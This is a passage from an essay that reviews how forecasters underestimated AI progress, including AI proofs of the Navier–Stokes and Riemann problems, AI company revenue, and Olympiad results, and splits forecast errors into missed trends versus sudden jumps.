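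Mayland's prediction was much higher than this, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem, which would have meant mid-2026. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

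The base rate recorded what people could do, and it failed once machines did most of the work. Mayland and the rest of the panel were right to depart from it, but they should have gone further. An informed guess by someone close to the research was more useful here than a century of history, although DeepMind was not the company that succeeded. Any lesson drawn from this should also account for the informed guesses by company leaders that proved wrong.

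Oddly, the panel may still score well on part of this question. Mayland gave only 2% for 2027, because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognizes a solution. That forecast will probably come true, even though AI had solved two of the problems by the end of 2026. The result for 2030 is less certain than it sounds. Seven years passed between the publication of the one earlier solution and the institute's announcement. The institute has not decided whether a proof found with AI can win the prize, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

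### Underestimating a trend and missing a jump

Forecasters who are too low about AI may have made either of two mistakes. They may have failed to follow a steady trend, or AI may have left the trend. Only the second counts against gradualism. The error splits into two parts:

outcome − forecast = (trend − forecast) + (outcome − trend).

AI companies' combined revenue is an example. The forecast was $16 billion, but revenue reached $30.4 billion, an error of $14.4 billion. Revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but the survey had given people an older, lower figure. Many of them assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, so $3.2 billion of the error came from forecasting less than a tripling, and the other $11.2 billion came from revenue more than tripling. That $11.2 billion is a large surprise in dollars, but if revenue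 tripled every year, it would take only five more months to grow from $19.2 billion to $30.4 billion.

The error on the hacking test seems to be mostly of the first kind. Epoch AI read the reasons some forecasters gave and found that they tended to stress how hard the test was instead of extending past scores. Some also thought that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, and neither mistake has to do with sudden jumps in capability.

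In 2022, nobody could fit a trend to AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. After Google's silver medal in 2024, a forecaster who gave gold in 2025 a very low chance would have been ignoring the best evidence available.

The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case to classify, because a proof either exists or doesn't, and there is no earlier series of values to extend. Yudkowsky says that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2050. But there had been signs. Claude had greatly improved the bound on the zeta function's zeros in August, and in October OpenAI published a result on a weaker version of the hypothesis, which Tao called the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years.

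A weaker version came about six weeks before the full proof, as gradualists expect. Forecasters who had taken it seriously should have moved their predicted date much closer, and to that extent they underestimated a trend. But six weeks is very little warning, and Christiano's argument had always left open how long the gap would be.
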